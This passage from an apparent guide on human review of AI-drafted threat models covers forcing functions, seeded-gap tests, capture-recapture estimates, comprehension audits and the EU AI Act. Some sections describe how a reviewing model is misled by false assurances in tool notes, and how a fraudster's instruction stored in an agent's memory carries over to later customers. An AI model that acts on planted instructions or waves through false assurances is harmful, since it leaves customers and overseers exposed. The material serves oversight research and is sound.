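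Asking a model to challenge a person's list also caused a problem in the trial, because the model often repeated the clinician's answers. Clinicians who went first pasted the case and their own answers into the model, which had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering those answers. In a sample of 29 such cases, the model's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the model hadn't seen a clinician's answers, the figure was 3%.

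The bank can prevent this by having the model write its list in a separate session before anyone shows it the reviewer's. That takes minutes, so a challenge works best alongside independent lists. The reviewer can then ask the model what is missing from both.

The procedure should include the wording of that request, because people seldom make it unprompted. In *ChatGPT, what am I missing?*, Ma, Jazmati and colleagues (2026) had 800 people prepare for a negotiation over food aid to a refugee camp, most of them with a model's help. Participants rarely asked the model to verify or challenge the analysis.

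### When people decide before seeing the machine's answer

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several cognitive forcing functions, which are ways of making people think before they accept a machine's answer. In their online experiment, 199 participants looked at photos of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested replacements.

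In a quarter of the questions, the AI failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate, so its list had a gap like the one in the bank's draft, except that participants could see the missing ingredient in the photo. Some participants saw the AI's answer immediately, with an explanation. Others saw it only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button.

| | No AI | AI's answer shown immediately | Forcing designs |
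|---|---|---|---|
| Found the main source, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the main source when the AI had missed it | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it had missed the main source | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI had missed the main source, the forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct choices (an effect of 0.66 standard deviations) and made people less likely to follow the AI's mistake (0.36 standard deviations). But people without any AI did far better on these questions, and forcing made no difference to overall accuracy. The three designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that writing down an answer works better than waiting.

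People who saw the AI's answer immediately were over 80% less likely to find what it had missed than people who had no AI. That is much closer to the 90% loss Siddique assumes than the losses among Levy's clinicians and Skitka's students were. The bank's reviewer might lose less, because she can add the contractors and keep the other threats, while participants could replace only one ingredient.

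When the AI was wrong, participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. They also rated the forcing designs as more complex. The average difference in liking was small and could have been due to chance, but participants who enjoy demanding mental work liked the forcing designs significantly less, even though forcing helped them. Complaints from reviewers about having to write their own list would therefore be a poor reason for the bank to drop the requirement.

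Forcing people to think doesn't always reduce the bias that AI recommendations cause. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three methods of forcing thought failed to do so in psychiatric judgments of violence risk.

The evidence for adding questions to the draft is also weak. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts, some with planted errors. People who first had to identify a plan's assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who had to consider what would happen if a step changed. The effect was small (Cramér's V = 0.19), and neither group differed significantly from people who got no questions. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group had lower odds of giving accurate feedback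 than the group without questions. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful, which is another reason not to judge a review method by its popularity.

An AI's answer can lead people to misjudge a case they would have judged well on their own. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people to rate three defendants' probability of guilt as low, medium or high. In one case, the AI's assessment contradicted the testimony.

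Of the people who judged that case before seeing the wrong assessment, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen it. But once the first group had seen the assessment and could respond to it, only 43% gave the right answer. That was not significantly better than the 34% among people who saw the assessment before judging.

Of the 74 people who judged first, 32 ended up wrong by choosing "medium" and 10 by agreeing with the AI. A reviewer might similarly reduce "contractors can copy card numbers from the logs" to a vague line about staff access. People who judged first also did worse on the other two cases, where the AI was right. On their own, 35% of them got both cases right, compared with 63% of those who had seen the AI's assessment.

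Experts may have the opposite problem. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eight of them made provisional decisions before seeing the AI's. They then changed only 70 of 10,560 decisions, or about 5% of those on which they disagreed with the AI, although the AI was more accurate than they were. They took no longer than the radiologists who saw the AI's findings immediately, but rated the AI less useful.

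The bank's rule for merging lists guards against both problems. It keeps the reviewer's threats even if the model's draft makes her doubt them, and the model's threats even if she is attached to her own list. The merged list will contain more wrong entries, but these are easier to find than missing ones.

The colleague who merges the lists must also recognise when two entries describe the same threat in different words. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes software that compares hazard analyses by different models. An early version reported total disagreement because the models had used different names for the same things. A later version counted shared words, but a method that compared meanings found 43 to 61 percentage points more matches. But merging too freely is riskier than missing a match, because a threat about contractors could be lost in a general entry about unauthorised access.

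### Checking the draft against other records

If the inventory comes from the same system description as the draft, it will probably have the same gaps. The bank's colleague should therefore start from records that people keep for other reasons. Either of two such records would reveal the contractors: the access list for the chat logs would include accounts at an outside firm, and the supplier invoices would show that the bank pays this firm to read conversations.

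Neither would necessarily show the agent's memory, which would appear in the storage settings as a database the agent can write to in one session and read in the next. An engineer's diagram might include this database but leave out the contractors, so the colleague needs more than one kind of record.

The reviewer then goes through the inventory line by line. Each component and data flow must have either a threat on the list or a written reason for excluding it. The main advantage of this almost clerical work is that the reviewer doesn't have to think of the contractors herself, because she will see their line with nothing beside it.

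When a reviewer writes down her reasons, other people can dispute them. For example, she might exclude the contractors because they have signed confidentiality agreements, and consider the matter settled. If she writes that reason down, a colleague can point out that an agreement doesn't stop anyone from copying a card number. For each reason, she should also record the evidence, such as an access record or a test, and the change that would make the bank reconsider.

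The bank should also decide what to exclude before it has any test results, so that nobody is tempted to exclude the part of the system that did badly. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) proposes a similar order for social science done with AI, in which researchers make key decisions before they can see the resulting estimates. It contains no observations of how people behave at these decision points. Auditors should still be able to widen the scope if testing reveals a new danger.

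To check the draft against a past incident, the reviewer asks whether something similar could happen at the bank, and which entry would have led someone to test for it. Anthropic failed to consider its human feedback platforms, so the reviewer might ask which outsiders can see the agent's conversations. The draft has no entry about that.

Knight Capital's bad software release is a reason to ask what would stop a faulty update from making the agent issue thousands of refunds. If the draft considers only fraudsters, it has another gap because it leaves out faulty updates.

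The incidents should come from a collection that somebody else maintains. If the drafting model chooses them, it may pick those that match the threats it has already listed. Even a good collection covers only failures that people have noticed and reported.

More generally, a prompt helps most with what it names. In the negotiation experiment by Ma and colleagues, participants whose AI tool had headings from a field manual for humanitarian negotiators covered 2.4 percentage points more of what a good preparation should contain than participants with an ordinary chatbot. The gain was 7.9 points for the main conflicts between the two sides, which the headings named. They showed no detectable gain in identifying the risks of the deal they proposed.

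For this reason the reviewer also needs time to search beyond any list, and she should not spend that time on editing. It is easy to keep editing because she can always find another sentence to improve, while an hour of searching may produce nothing. She could follow one conversation from when a customer types it to when the bank deletes the last copy, asking at each point who can read or change it. She could also call people who work with the agent and ask what they would worry about.

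During the search, she can record each idea in a few words and write the full entry later, because Beck and colleagues found that people correct fewer errors when a correction takes effort. She should also record where she looked. The bank can check whether these hours are useful with **seeded gaps**, items that someone deliberately removes from a draft to see whether reviewers notice.

| Check | Contractors who read the logs | Memory kept between sessions |
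|---|---|---|
| Access lists and supplier invoices | Finds them | Probably misses it |
| Storage settings | Probably misses them | Finds it |
| Written reasons for exclusions | Raises them once the inventory includes them | Raises it once the inventory includes it |
| Past incidents | Finds them through Anthropic's case | Misses it unless the collection has a similar failure |
| Following one conversation | Finds them if someone knows who opens the logs | Finds it if someone knows what the agent saves |

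### Making a model fill in every slot

Software can make a model search more systematically. The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (July 2026) does this for systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA). A model first describes, in its own way, the diagram of who gives which commands. The software then creates slots from that diagram, and the model must fill each one with an unsafe command or a reason the slot does not apply.

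Part of the bank's analysis might look like this.

| Controller and command | Not given when needed | Given when unsafe | Given at the wrong time | Stopped too soon or continued too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent issues a refund | A customer isn't paid what they are owed | A fraudster is paid | A late confirmation leads to a second refund | Does not apply, because a refund is one payment |
| Agent saves a note to memory | The agent forgets a fraud warning | The agent keeps a fraudster's instruction | The agent saves a note before checking who the customer is | The agent keeps using the note with the next customer |
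| Contractor copies text from a log | No slot | No slot | No slot | No slot |

Having to fill every slot should expose the danger from the memory, as long as the diagram shows saving a note as a command. A model without slots to fill might list the fraudster's instruction and stop before listing the note that affects the next customer.

The real output would have no row for the contractors, because they aren't on the diagram. Suppose the diagram has five controllers with four commands each. The software opens 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 slots, and coverage is 100% once the model has filled them all. If the contractors should have been on the diagram with two commands, there should have been 88 slots, but nothing in the 80 answers would show that.

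Even an analyst who knew about the contractors might leave them off the diagram, because the contractors read the logs but don't give the agent instructions.

The tool runs eight automatic checks for faults such as vague language and missing links between entries, but none of them compares the diagram with the real system. It won't produce a PDF or send an email until the analysis passes or an engineer writes a reason for overriding the result.

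Models from five companies identified between 45 and 183 unsafe commands per system. Some of that variation probably comes from how many controllers and commands each model put on its diagram, since a smaller diagram leaves fewer commands to check.

The bank should therefore compare the diagram with the inventory before the software opens any slots. If the colleague adds the contractors then, the software will require four answers about each thing they can do. It won't require those answers if the colleague adds the contractors later as a single threat.

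### Using a second model as a reviewer

A second model can review the scope quickly and cheaply, but second models found omissions far more reliably in Shin's short scan descriptions than in Fox and colleagues' medical notes. How well a second model reviews a scope may depend on how it treats the claims it reads.

Liu and Gao (2026) studied this in *Trusting the Tool*, using models that look for security flaws in short pieces of code. Some pieces had a known flaw and others had the flaw fixed. The models also received notes that appeared to come from another tool, some of which were deliberately false. A false assurance claimed that a missing safety check was there, and a false alarm claimed that an existing check was missing. The models could have detected either by reading the code.

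One DeepSeek model found 75% of the flawed pieces of code when given true notes, but only 64% when given false assurances about the same code. In later tests, false assurances reduced detection by 13 to 19 percentage points in four of seven other models. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy and sometimes improved it, because the models looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

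In the bank's scope, a threat resembles an alarm and a reason for an exclusion resembles an assurance. A second model might examine all 40 threats carefully but accept "the chat logs are out of scope because only authorised staff can read them" without checking who has access. It might also accept the drafting model's statement that an STPA slot doesn't apply, even though mistakes in these two kinds of entry are the ones that create gaps.

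Liu and Gao found no instruction that reliably solved the problem. Telling a model to treat assurances as claims to verify helped at first, but the improvement disappeared when they repeated the test on new code. Having the model check each note in a separate request, then showing it which notes had failed, worked better. On 300 new pairs of flawed and fixed code, this raised one model's accuracy by 12 percentage points when the assurances were false. Another model's gain was half as large and could have been due to chance.

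The bank could similarly submit each exclusion separately, with the record meant to support it. A model given both the sentence about authorised staff and the access list for the logs has a good chance of detecting the accounts at an outside firm.

A checklist could make the review worse. In a pilot with 30 pairs of flawed and fixed code, a model judged 10 pairs correctly without notes, but only five or six when it had to work through the notes as a checklist, because it declared more code safe after finishing the list. The pilot was small and involved one model, but it is a good reason to ask the second model for missing threats before it checks the ones already listed.

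A model from a different company may share the first one's weaknesses. In Liu and Gao's later tests of seven models, false assurances shifted verdicts toward their claim by 16 percentage points more, on average, than false alarms did. The models came from four Chinese companies, and the study included none from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

The overlap is far from complete, however. In Shin's tests, Claude Opus 4.8 usually reported the urgent finding, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely did, so a second company's model could catch some of the first one's omissions. But if both models work from a system description that omits the contractors, giving either model the access list for the chat logs would help the bank more than adding the second model.

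## Measuring whether reviewers correct the draft, and what a sign-off proves

The bank could follow every step of that procedure and still approve a threat model that omits the contractors, so it needs to measure how often its reviewers miss gaps. Counting their changes to each draft is easiest, but reviewers can reword a lot without adding anything, like the doctors who edited faulty replies without fixing them.

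Counting only new threats is better, but a reviewer who adds none may have had a complete draft or may have searched badly. Software teams have the same difficulty when they inspect documents for defects. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) explain in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* that some teams compare the number of defects found with their historical average, taking a high count as a sign of a poor document and a low count as a sign of a poor inspection. This works only if all documents have roughly the same density of defects.

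A quota is also a problem, because inspectors may be tempted to stop once they meet it. If the bank required three new threats per draft, it would probably get only three, and they might all be forms of refund fraud.

### Removing known threats to see who restores them

In a seeded-gap test, the bank removes threats that it knows belong in a draft and counts how many the reviewer restores. A colleague of the reviewer could run it like this:

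1. The colleague picks confirmed threats from the draft and saves a dated record of them where the reviewer can't see it.
2. The colleague deletes each one along with its traces, such as a skipped number or a cross-reference.
3. The reviewer works as she normally would, with the usual time and records.
4. The colleague compares the approved version with the record. A gap counts as restored if the new entry would lead a tester to the danger, however roughly she worded it.
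5. The colleague puts back every threat that is still missing, and another person confirms this before the audit starts.

Without the last step, the test itself could leave a hole in the audit.

The bank could remove four threats from each of five drafts, since anyone would notice 20 missing from a list of 40. If reviewers restored 7 of the 20, their correction rate would be 35%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 18% to 57%. The bank couldn't tell whether they miss four fifths of the removed threats or fewer than half. If they restored 28 of 80, the interval would narrow to about 25% to 46%. Both intervals are correct only if each removed threat is an independent trial. A tired reviewer may miss all four in a draft, so the real uncertainty is greater.

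The gaps can also be too easy to find. Briand and colleagues trace seeding to Mills, who in 1972 proposed planting artificial defects in software before testing it. Later critics found that planted defects were much easier to find than natural ones. The same could happen with the threats the colleague removes. If the colleague removes "an impostor asks for someone else's balance", most reviewers will soon think of it, because it is among the first things anyone would list.

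Real omissions make better seeds. In the experiments that Briand and colleagues drew on, the experimenters took software requirements documents and put back defects, including some omissions, that had arisen when people wrote the documents or had come to light later in development. The bank could similarly record every threat that a model's draft missed and somebody later found. Once it knew about the contractors, it could remove the matching entry from drafts for its other systems. Even then, the correction rate probably overstates how well reviewers do, because each seed is a threat that somebody eventually thought of.

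Seeds also allow a rough estimate of how many real gaps the draft had. Suppose the reviewers restore 7 of the 20 removed threats and also add three valid threats that were missing from the original draft. If they find real gaps at the same 35% rate, the draft had about nine (3 ÷ 0.35), and about six remain. If real gaps are half as easy to find, it had about 17, and about 14 remain.

Reviewers who know that every draft has four seeded gaps may stop looking after they find four. The bank should tell reviewers that it runs such tests, but it should vary the number of gaps and add none to some drafts.

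A correction rate of 35% doesn't show that starting from a draft did any harm. To test that, the bank needs a comparison group that works without a draft. It should assign people at random and give both groups the same system description and the same amount of time. It can then check how many of the 20 removed threats the people without a draft listed.

Skitka's experiment with 80 students is a good model because students with and without a computer aid faced the same six events that the aid failed to announce. Any response to an event, even a wrong one, counted as noticing it, so skill at the task didn't distort the comparison. The bank can't replace such a test by asking reviewers whether they trust the draft. Skitka's students believed on average that their aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, yet they missed far more of the unannounced events than students without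 it.

If the people without a draft list 12 of the 20 threats and those with one list 7, the draft may have narrowed the search. But chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in five, so the bank would have to pool results from many audits. If the people without a draft list only 6, the draft probably isn't the main problem, and the reviewers may not know enough about the system.

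### Estimating what two lists both missed

Seeded gaps test whether people find threats already in the bank. **Capture-recapture** estimates how many threats the bank is missing, based on the overlap between two lists. Biologists developed it to count animals. They catch some, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. If few animals in the second batch have marks, the population must be much larger than the first batch.

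For threats, the model's list is the first catch and the reviewer's is the second. Suppose that in another audit the model lists 40 valid threats and the reviewer, who hasn't seen them, lists 30, with 20 threats on both lists. *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) sets out this kind of result in a table with one unknown cell.

| | On the reviewer's list | Not on the reviewer's list |
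|---|---|---|
| On the model's list | 20 | 20 |
| Not on the model's list | 10 | Unknown |

The reviewer found half of the model's 40 threats. If she also found half of all the threats there are, then her 30 are half of 60. In general:

estimated total = first list × second list ÷ number on both

Here that gives an estimated total of 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60 threats. Together the two lists contain 50 different threats, so about 10 are on neither. Even if the method's assumptions hold, a 95% range for the total is about 50 to 70, so the number missing could be anywhere from almost none to about 20.

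Now suppose the reviewer had read the model's draft before listing her 30 threats, and 28 of them match it. The estimate falls to 40 × 30 ÷ 28, or about 43. The two lists now contain 42 different threats, so only about one seems to be missing. The system hasn't changed. The lists overlap more because one influenced the other, but under the formula a larger overlap always implies that fewer threats are left to find. An auditor therefore can't rely on the overlap without proof of which list was written first, which is one reason for the reviewer to save a dated copy of hers.

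Shared blind spots cause the same error even when neither the reviewer nor the model has seen the other's list. For example, a system might have 100 threats, 50 easy to find and 50 hard. If the reviewer and the model each find 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, each lists 50. By chance alone, they would share about 32 easy threats and two hard ones. The estimated total is then 50 × 50 ÷ 34, or about 74. Together they have listed 66, so about eight threats seem to be missing, but the real number is 34.

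The contractors are a more extreme case. If they are on neither list because the system description left them out, no formula based on those lists can allow for them.

The estimate can also be too high. If one person looks only for technical threats and another only for threats from staff, their lists will barely overlap. With five shared threats instead of 20, the formula gives a total of 240. Choosing people with different knowledge is the best way to find threats, but it can inflate this estimate. Wrong entries also inflate it, as does counting one threat twice because two people worded it differently. In the requirements experiments, two people matched up defects that inspectors had described in different ways.

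Software inspectors have used capture-recapture since 1992 (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004, *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*). Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the method on eight sets of inspection results. In each set, six to eight software professionals at NASA had read a document with 15 to 29 known defects. The estimated defect counts tended to be too low, and no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors.

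El-Emam and Laitenberger were more optimistic about two inspectors, but they asked whether the estimate led to the right decision about reinspecting a document. In their simulations, the best version led to better decisions than the usual practice of never inspecting twice. Both results can be true, since a rough estimate may be enough to show that more work is needed. However, the simulations represented code inspections, and the results may not hold for threat lists. A high estimate would give the bank good reason to keep searching, though a low one is only weak evidence that it can stop.

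Reviewers may be able to judge how much they have found. Briand and colleagues cite a study in which software inspectors estimated the share of defects they had found with a median error of zero, much better than the lawyers in Blair and Maron's study, who greatly overestimated their recall. But individual inspectors could still have been far off, because a median of zero means only that overestimates and underestimates balanced out.

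### Whether accountability makes people check

A signature is supposed to make a reviewer more careful because she will have to answer for the result. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this idea with people using an automated aid. Those held accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer automation-bias errors. Accountability is more promising than the training in Skitka's other experiment because it reduced both omission and commission errors, while the training reduced only commission errors.

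The results for professional pilots were less encouraging. Mosier and colleagues made some of their 25 pilots accountable, but this had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more, whatever the researchers had told them. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) also focuses on whether people perceived themselves as accountable. But careful people may both feel more accountable and check more, so the link between the two doesn't show that an organisation can make people feel accountable by asking for a signature.

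Professional pilots may have felt accountable before the experiment began, which could explain why the researchers' attempt to add accountability affected the students but not the pilots. A bank's reviewer is probably more like the pilots. Wilkins notes in a thesis that surprisingly little research exists on accountability in work with automation, so we may not have a firm answer soon.

What reviewers are held accountable for probably matters too. If the bank's managers ask the reviewer only whether she finished by Friday, she has a reason to approve the draft quickly, whereas asking how many seeded gaps she restored gives her a reason to search. But a bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference in Beck's experiment, which is a reason not to expect too much from incentives alone.

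### Comprehension audits

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (October 2026) proposed a stricter form of accountability for AI laboratories. In a **comprehension audit**, staff explain a piece of AI-assisted work to an independent auditor without AI help. The auditor chooses the work, which might be an experiment, a new dataset or a change to how a model is trained. The people responsible get little notice, so they can't study for the meeting, which might last 90 minutes. They may use an AI to find and display files but not to answer questions.

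They don't all have to understand everything, but for each important aspect at least one of them must. The proposal has three tiers of understanding. The questions about the bank's agent in the last column are invented.

| Tier | What it covers | A question for the bank's staff |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, how the software behaves, and the process people followed | Why does the agent keep notes between sessions, and who approved that? |
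| Familiarity | Key findings and the analysis of results | Which refund attacks worked, and how do you know? |
| Limited | The inner workings of models and the root causes of their behaviour | None, because staff need not know more than the field does |

The auditor then gives a pass, a conditional pass with a deadline for fixing the weakness, or a failure. After a failure, the laboratory must pause the release of every system that depends on the work, even for internal use, until the staff can show that they understand the work. A unit that fails repeatedly loses permission to release anything and must withdraw affected releases. Staff can appeal, and managers may not punish individuals for a poor result.

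Auditors would sample the work. If a quarter of a laboratory's projects would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, they need 90 audits for the same chance. Random sampling is therefore good at detecting a widespread loss of understanding but could easily miss one badly understood project.

Bodkin and colleagues argue that existing measures can't show whether a person understood the AI's work. Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how often staff intervene in the work of AI agents, but someone who understands none of that work can still intervene because a program crashed. Counting a reviewer's edits has the same weakness.

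As evidence that attention is falling, Bodkin and colleagues cite their analysis of code changes from 224 organisations with open-source AI projects. They compared the start of 2024, before AI agents were in common use, with the second quarter of 2026. They excluded accounts that submit changes in bulk from the main comparison.

By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of the 2024 rate for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for other changes. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes without signs of AI use, roughly the same share as in 2024, so a bank that recorded only whether a review had taken place would have missed the drop in comments.

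Reviewers may be giving about as much attention as before but spreading it over far more code, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean they have become lazier. The typical regular contributor submitted 183% more code, so even with a constant number of comments, the rate would have fallen to about 35% of its earlier level. Spreading the same attention over more code is still a reason for concern. The figures come from public projects, which may differ from work inside the laboratories, and a comment is only a rough sign of attention.

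Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit at a leading laboratory. The grading rules are untested, and the two worked examples in the proposal are fictional, drafted by Claude Fable and edited by people. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of at least 22 audits over three months, with results that would not bind the laboratory. The pilot would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time.

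The pilot would show whether auditors agree with one another and what the audits cost. But Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if the auditors found few problems, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work well or the audits were bad at detecting ignorance. The pilot could address this by including some work that the staff are known not to understand, much as seeded gaps provide known omissions.

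According to the proposal, the prospect of an audit should also make staff more careful. The proposal cites an earlier study by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable checked more. The later result with pilots gives reason to doubt that an audit would have this effect, because an audit imposes accountability from outside. But a failed audit can stop a release, a much stronger consequence than any the pilots faced.

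Whether a meeting about a drafted scope was useful would depend on what the auditor asked. The bank's reviewer might explain all 40 threats perfectly and never mention the contractors. The auditor would learn more by asking her who can read a customer's conversation, how she found out, and which threats she considered and rejected.

### What an outside assessor should ask for

An assessor who receives only the finished threat model can't tell how the bank produced it. Siddique points out that two hazard tables can look identical even if people reasoned thoroughly to produce one and accepted AI entries without searching further in the other. The assessor should therefore ask for records of the work.

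| Ask for | What to look for | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Who listed first | Dated copies of each list from before the merge | Someone may have read the draft before writing an "independent" list |
| What people added | Threats that came only from people, and what led to them | Reviewers may add trivial threats to seem thorough |
| Which exclusions people argued about | The objections, the evidence and who decided | A record with no arguments may mean that nobody felt able to object |
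| Time spent | Hours of searching, separate from hours of editing | An open file doesn't prove that anyone was reading it |
| Seeded-gap results | Gaps restored out of gaps removed, where the seeds came from, and the comparison group | Easy seeds produce a high score |

Some of these records are better evidence of a bad review than of a good one. If the time stamps show that the reviewer approved 40 threats in six minutes, she spent an average of nine seconds on each and can't have searched for others. If they show six hours, she may have searched carefully, or she may have left the file open while she did other work.

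Siddique suggests three questions for assessors, which overlap with this list:

1. Which order of work did people use for each part of the analysis?
2. If they started from the AI's draft, is the AI good enough for that to be no worse than having a person work alone?
3. Where did the safety claims come from?

The first question is the easiest to answer and the most useful, if the bank has kept dated copies. It also has to be asked about each activity separately, because the reviewer might have listed threats independently but let the model write all the reasons for exclusions.

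The second is much harder because Siddique's threshold depends on unmeasured values, including the AI's recall. An assessor could ask for something more modest, such as the share of threats from the bank's past audits that the model lists without having seen those audits. The bank would have to choose audits that the model couldn't have learned about in training.

The third question is how much people contributed. Siddique says that if most of the threats came from the AI and people only edited the wording, the quality of the analysis is limited by the AI's ability, not the reviewer's. The assessor can then learn very little from the reviewer's qualifications. However, a threat's origin doesn't measure its quality, and a good model may have left the reviewer little to add. The seeded-gap results help show whether the draft was strong or the review was weak.

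The reviewer's signature proves only that she accepted a particular document on a particular date. The bank could ask her to sign a fuller statement: "I listed 30 threats before opening the draft. Ten of them were not in it. I spent five hours searching and checked the access records for the chat logs. In this year's tests, reviewers using this procedure restored 7 of 20 removed threats." An assessor can check each sentence. The last also shows readers that the approved list may well have gaps, which a signature alone would not.

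### What the law and the standards require

The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. Article 14 covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include safety components of certain regulated products and systems for listed uses in areas such as education, asylum and criminal justice. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as of 27 July 2026. Providers must supply a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. Those people must also be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it.

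These rules don't apply yet because a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), they will apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of the Act's official standards, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects that the Act's demands on high-risk systems are excessive and that the amendment only delayed them.

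A model that drafts threat lists for a bank's audit isn't obviously high-risk under either heading, so Article 14 may never apply to it. Even where it does apply, Skitka's training experiment suggests that awareness may not be enough.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, identify a further problem: Article 14 gives the duty concerning automation bias to the provider, who controls the design and the instructions, but the organisation using the system controls workload, training and time pressure, which also contribute to the bias. A separate article requires that organisation to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible to read the two articles together, so that both parties have a duty. They also warn that providers may try to meet theirs just by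 adding a notice to the manual.

A breach would be hard to prove, because one bad decision is rarely enough to show automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the overseers' working conditions, including what they had been told and the time stamps on their decisions. The bank's dated lists and seeded-gap results would be useful evidence for or against the bank.

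The Act requires more than awareness when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately verify the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Separate verification matters because a second person watching the same screen made no significant difference in Skitka's experiment.

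Standards for outside assessment cover access more than what reviewers notice. AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published in 2025, is a voluntary checklist that outside evaluators can use to show they had basic independence, access and transparency. Bodkin and colleagues note that it doesn't require access to the people who built the system. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels that go further. From the second level up, auditors spend months with a company and can interview its staff about how processes work in practice, though not to test their understanding.

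Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. An audit against the standard checks whether a company has management processes, but not whether its staff understand the work. Both companies have also promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but neither promise includes a test of staff understanding.

US bank regulators revised their guidance on the risks of banks' models in 2026, but left out generative and agentic AI because it was "novel and rapidly evolving".

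International standards bodies are also drafting a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440-1, with an annex on AI tools for safety work. Siddique objects that, under the draft, a tool's output is either correct or incorrect, and the question is whether people can catch the errors. Under that approach, a model that listed 40 sensible threats but left out the contractors would not count as having malfunctioned.
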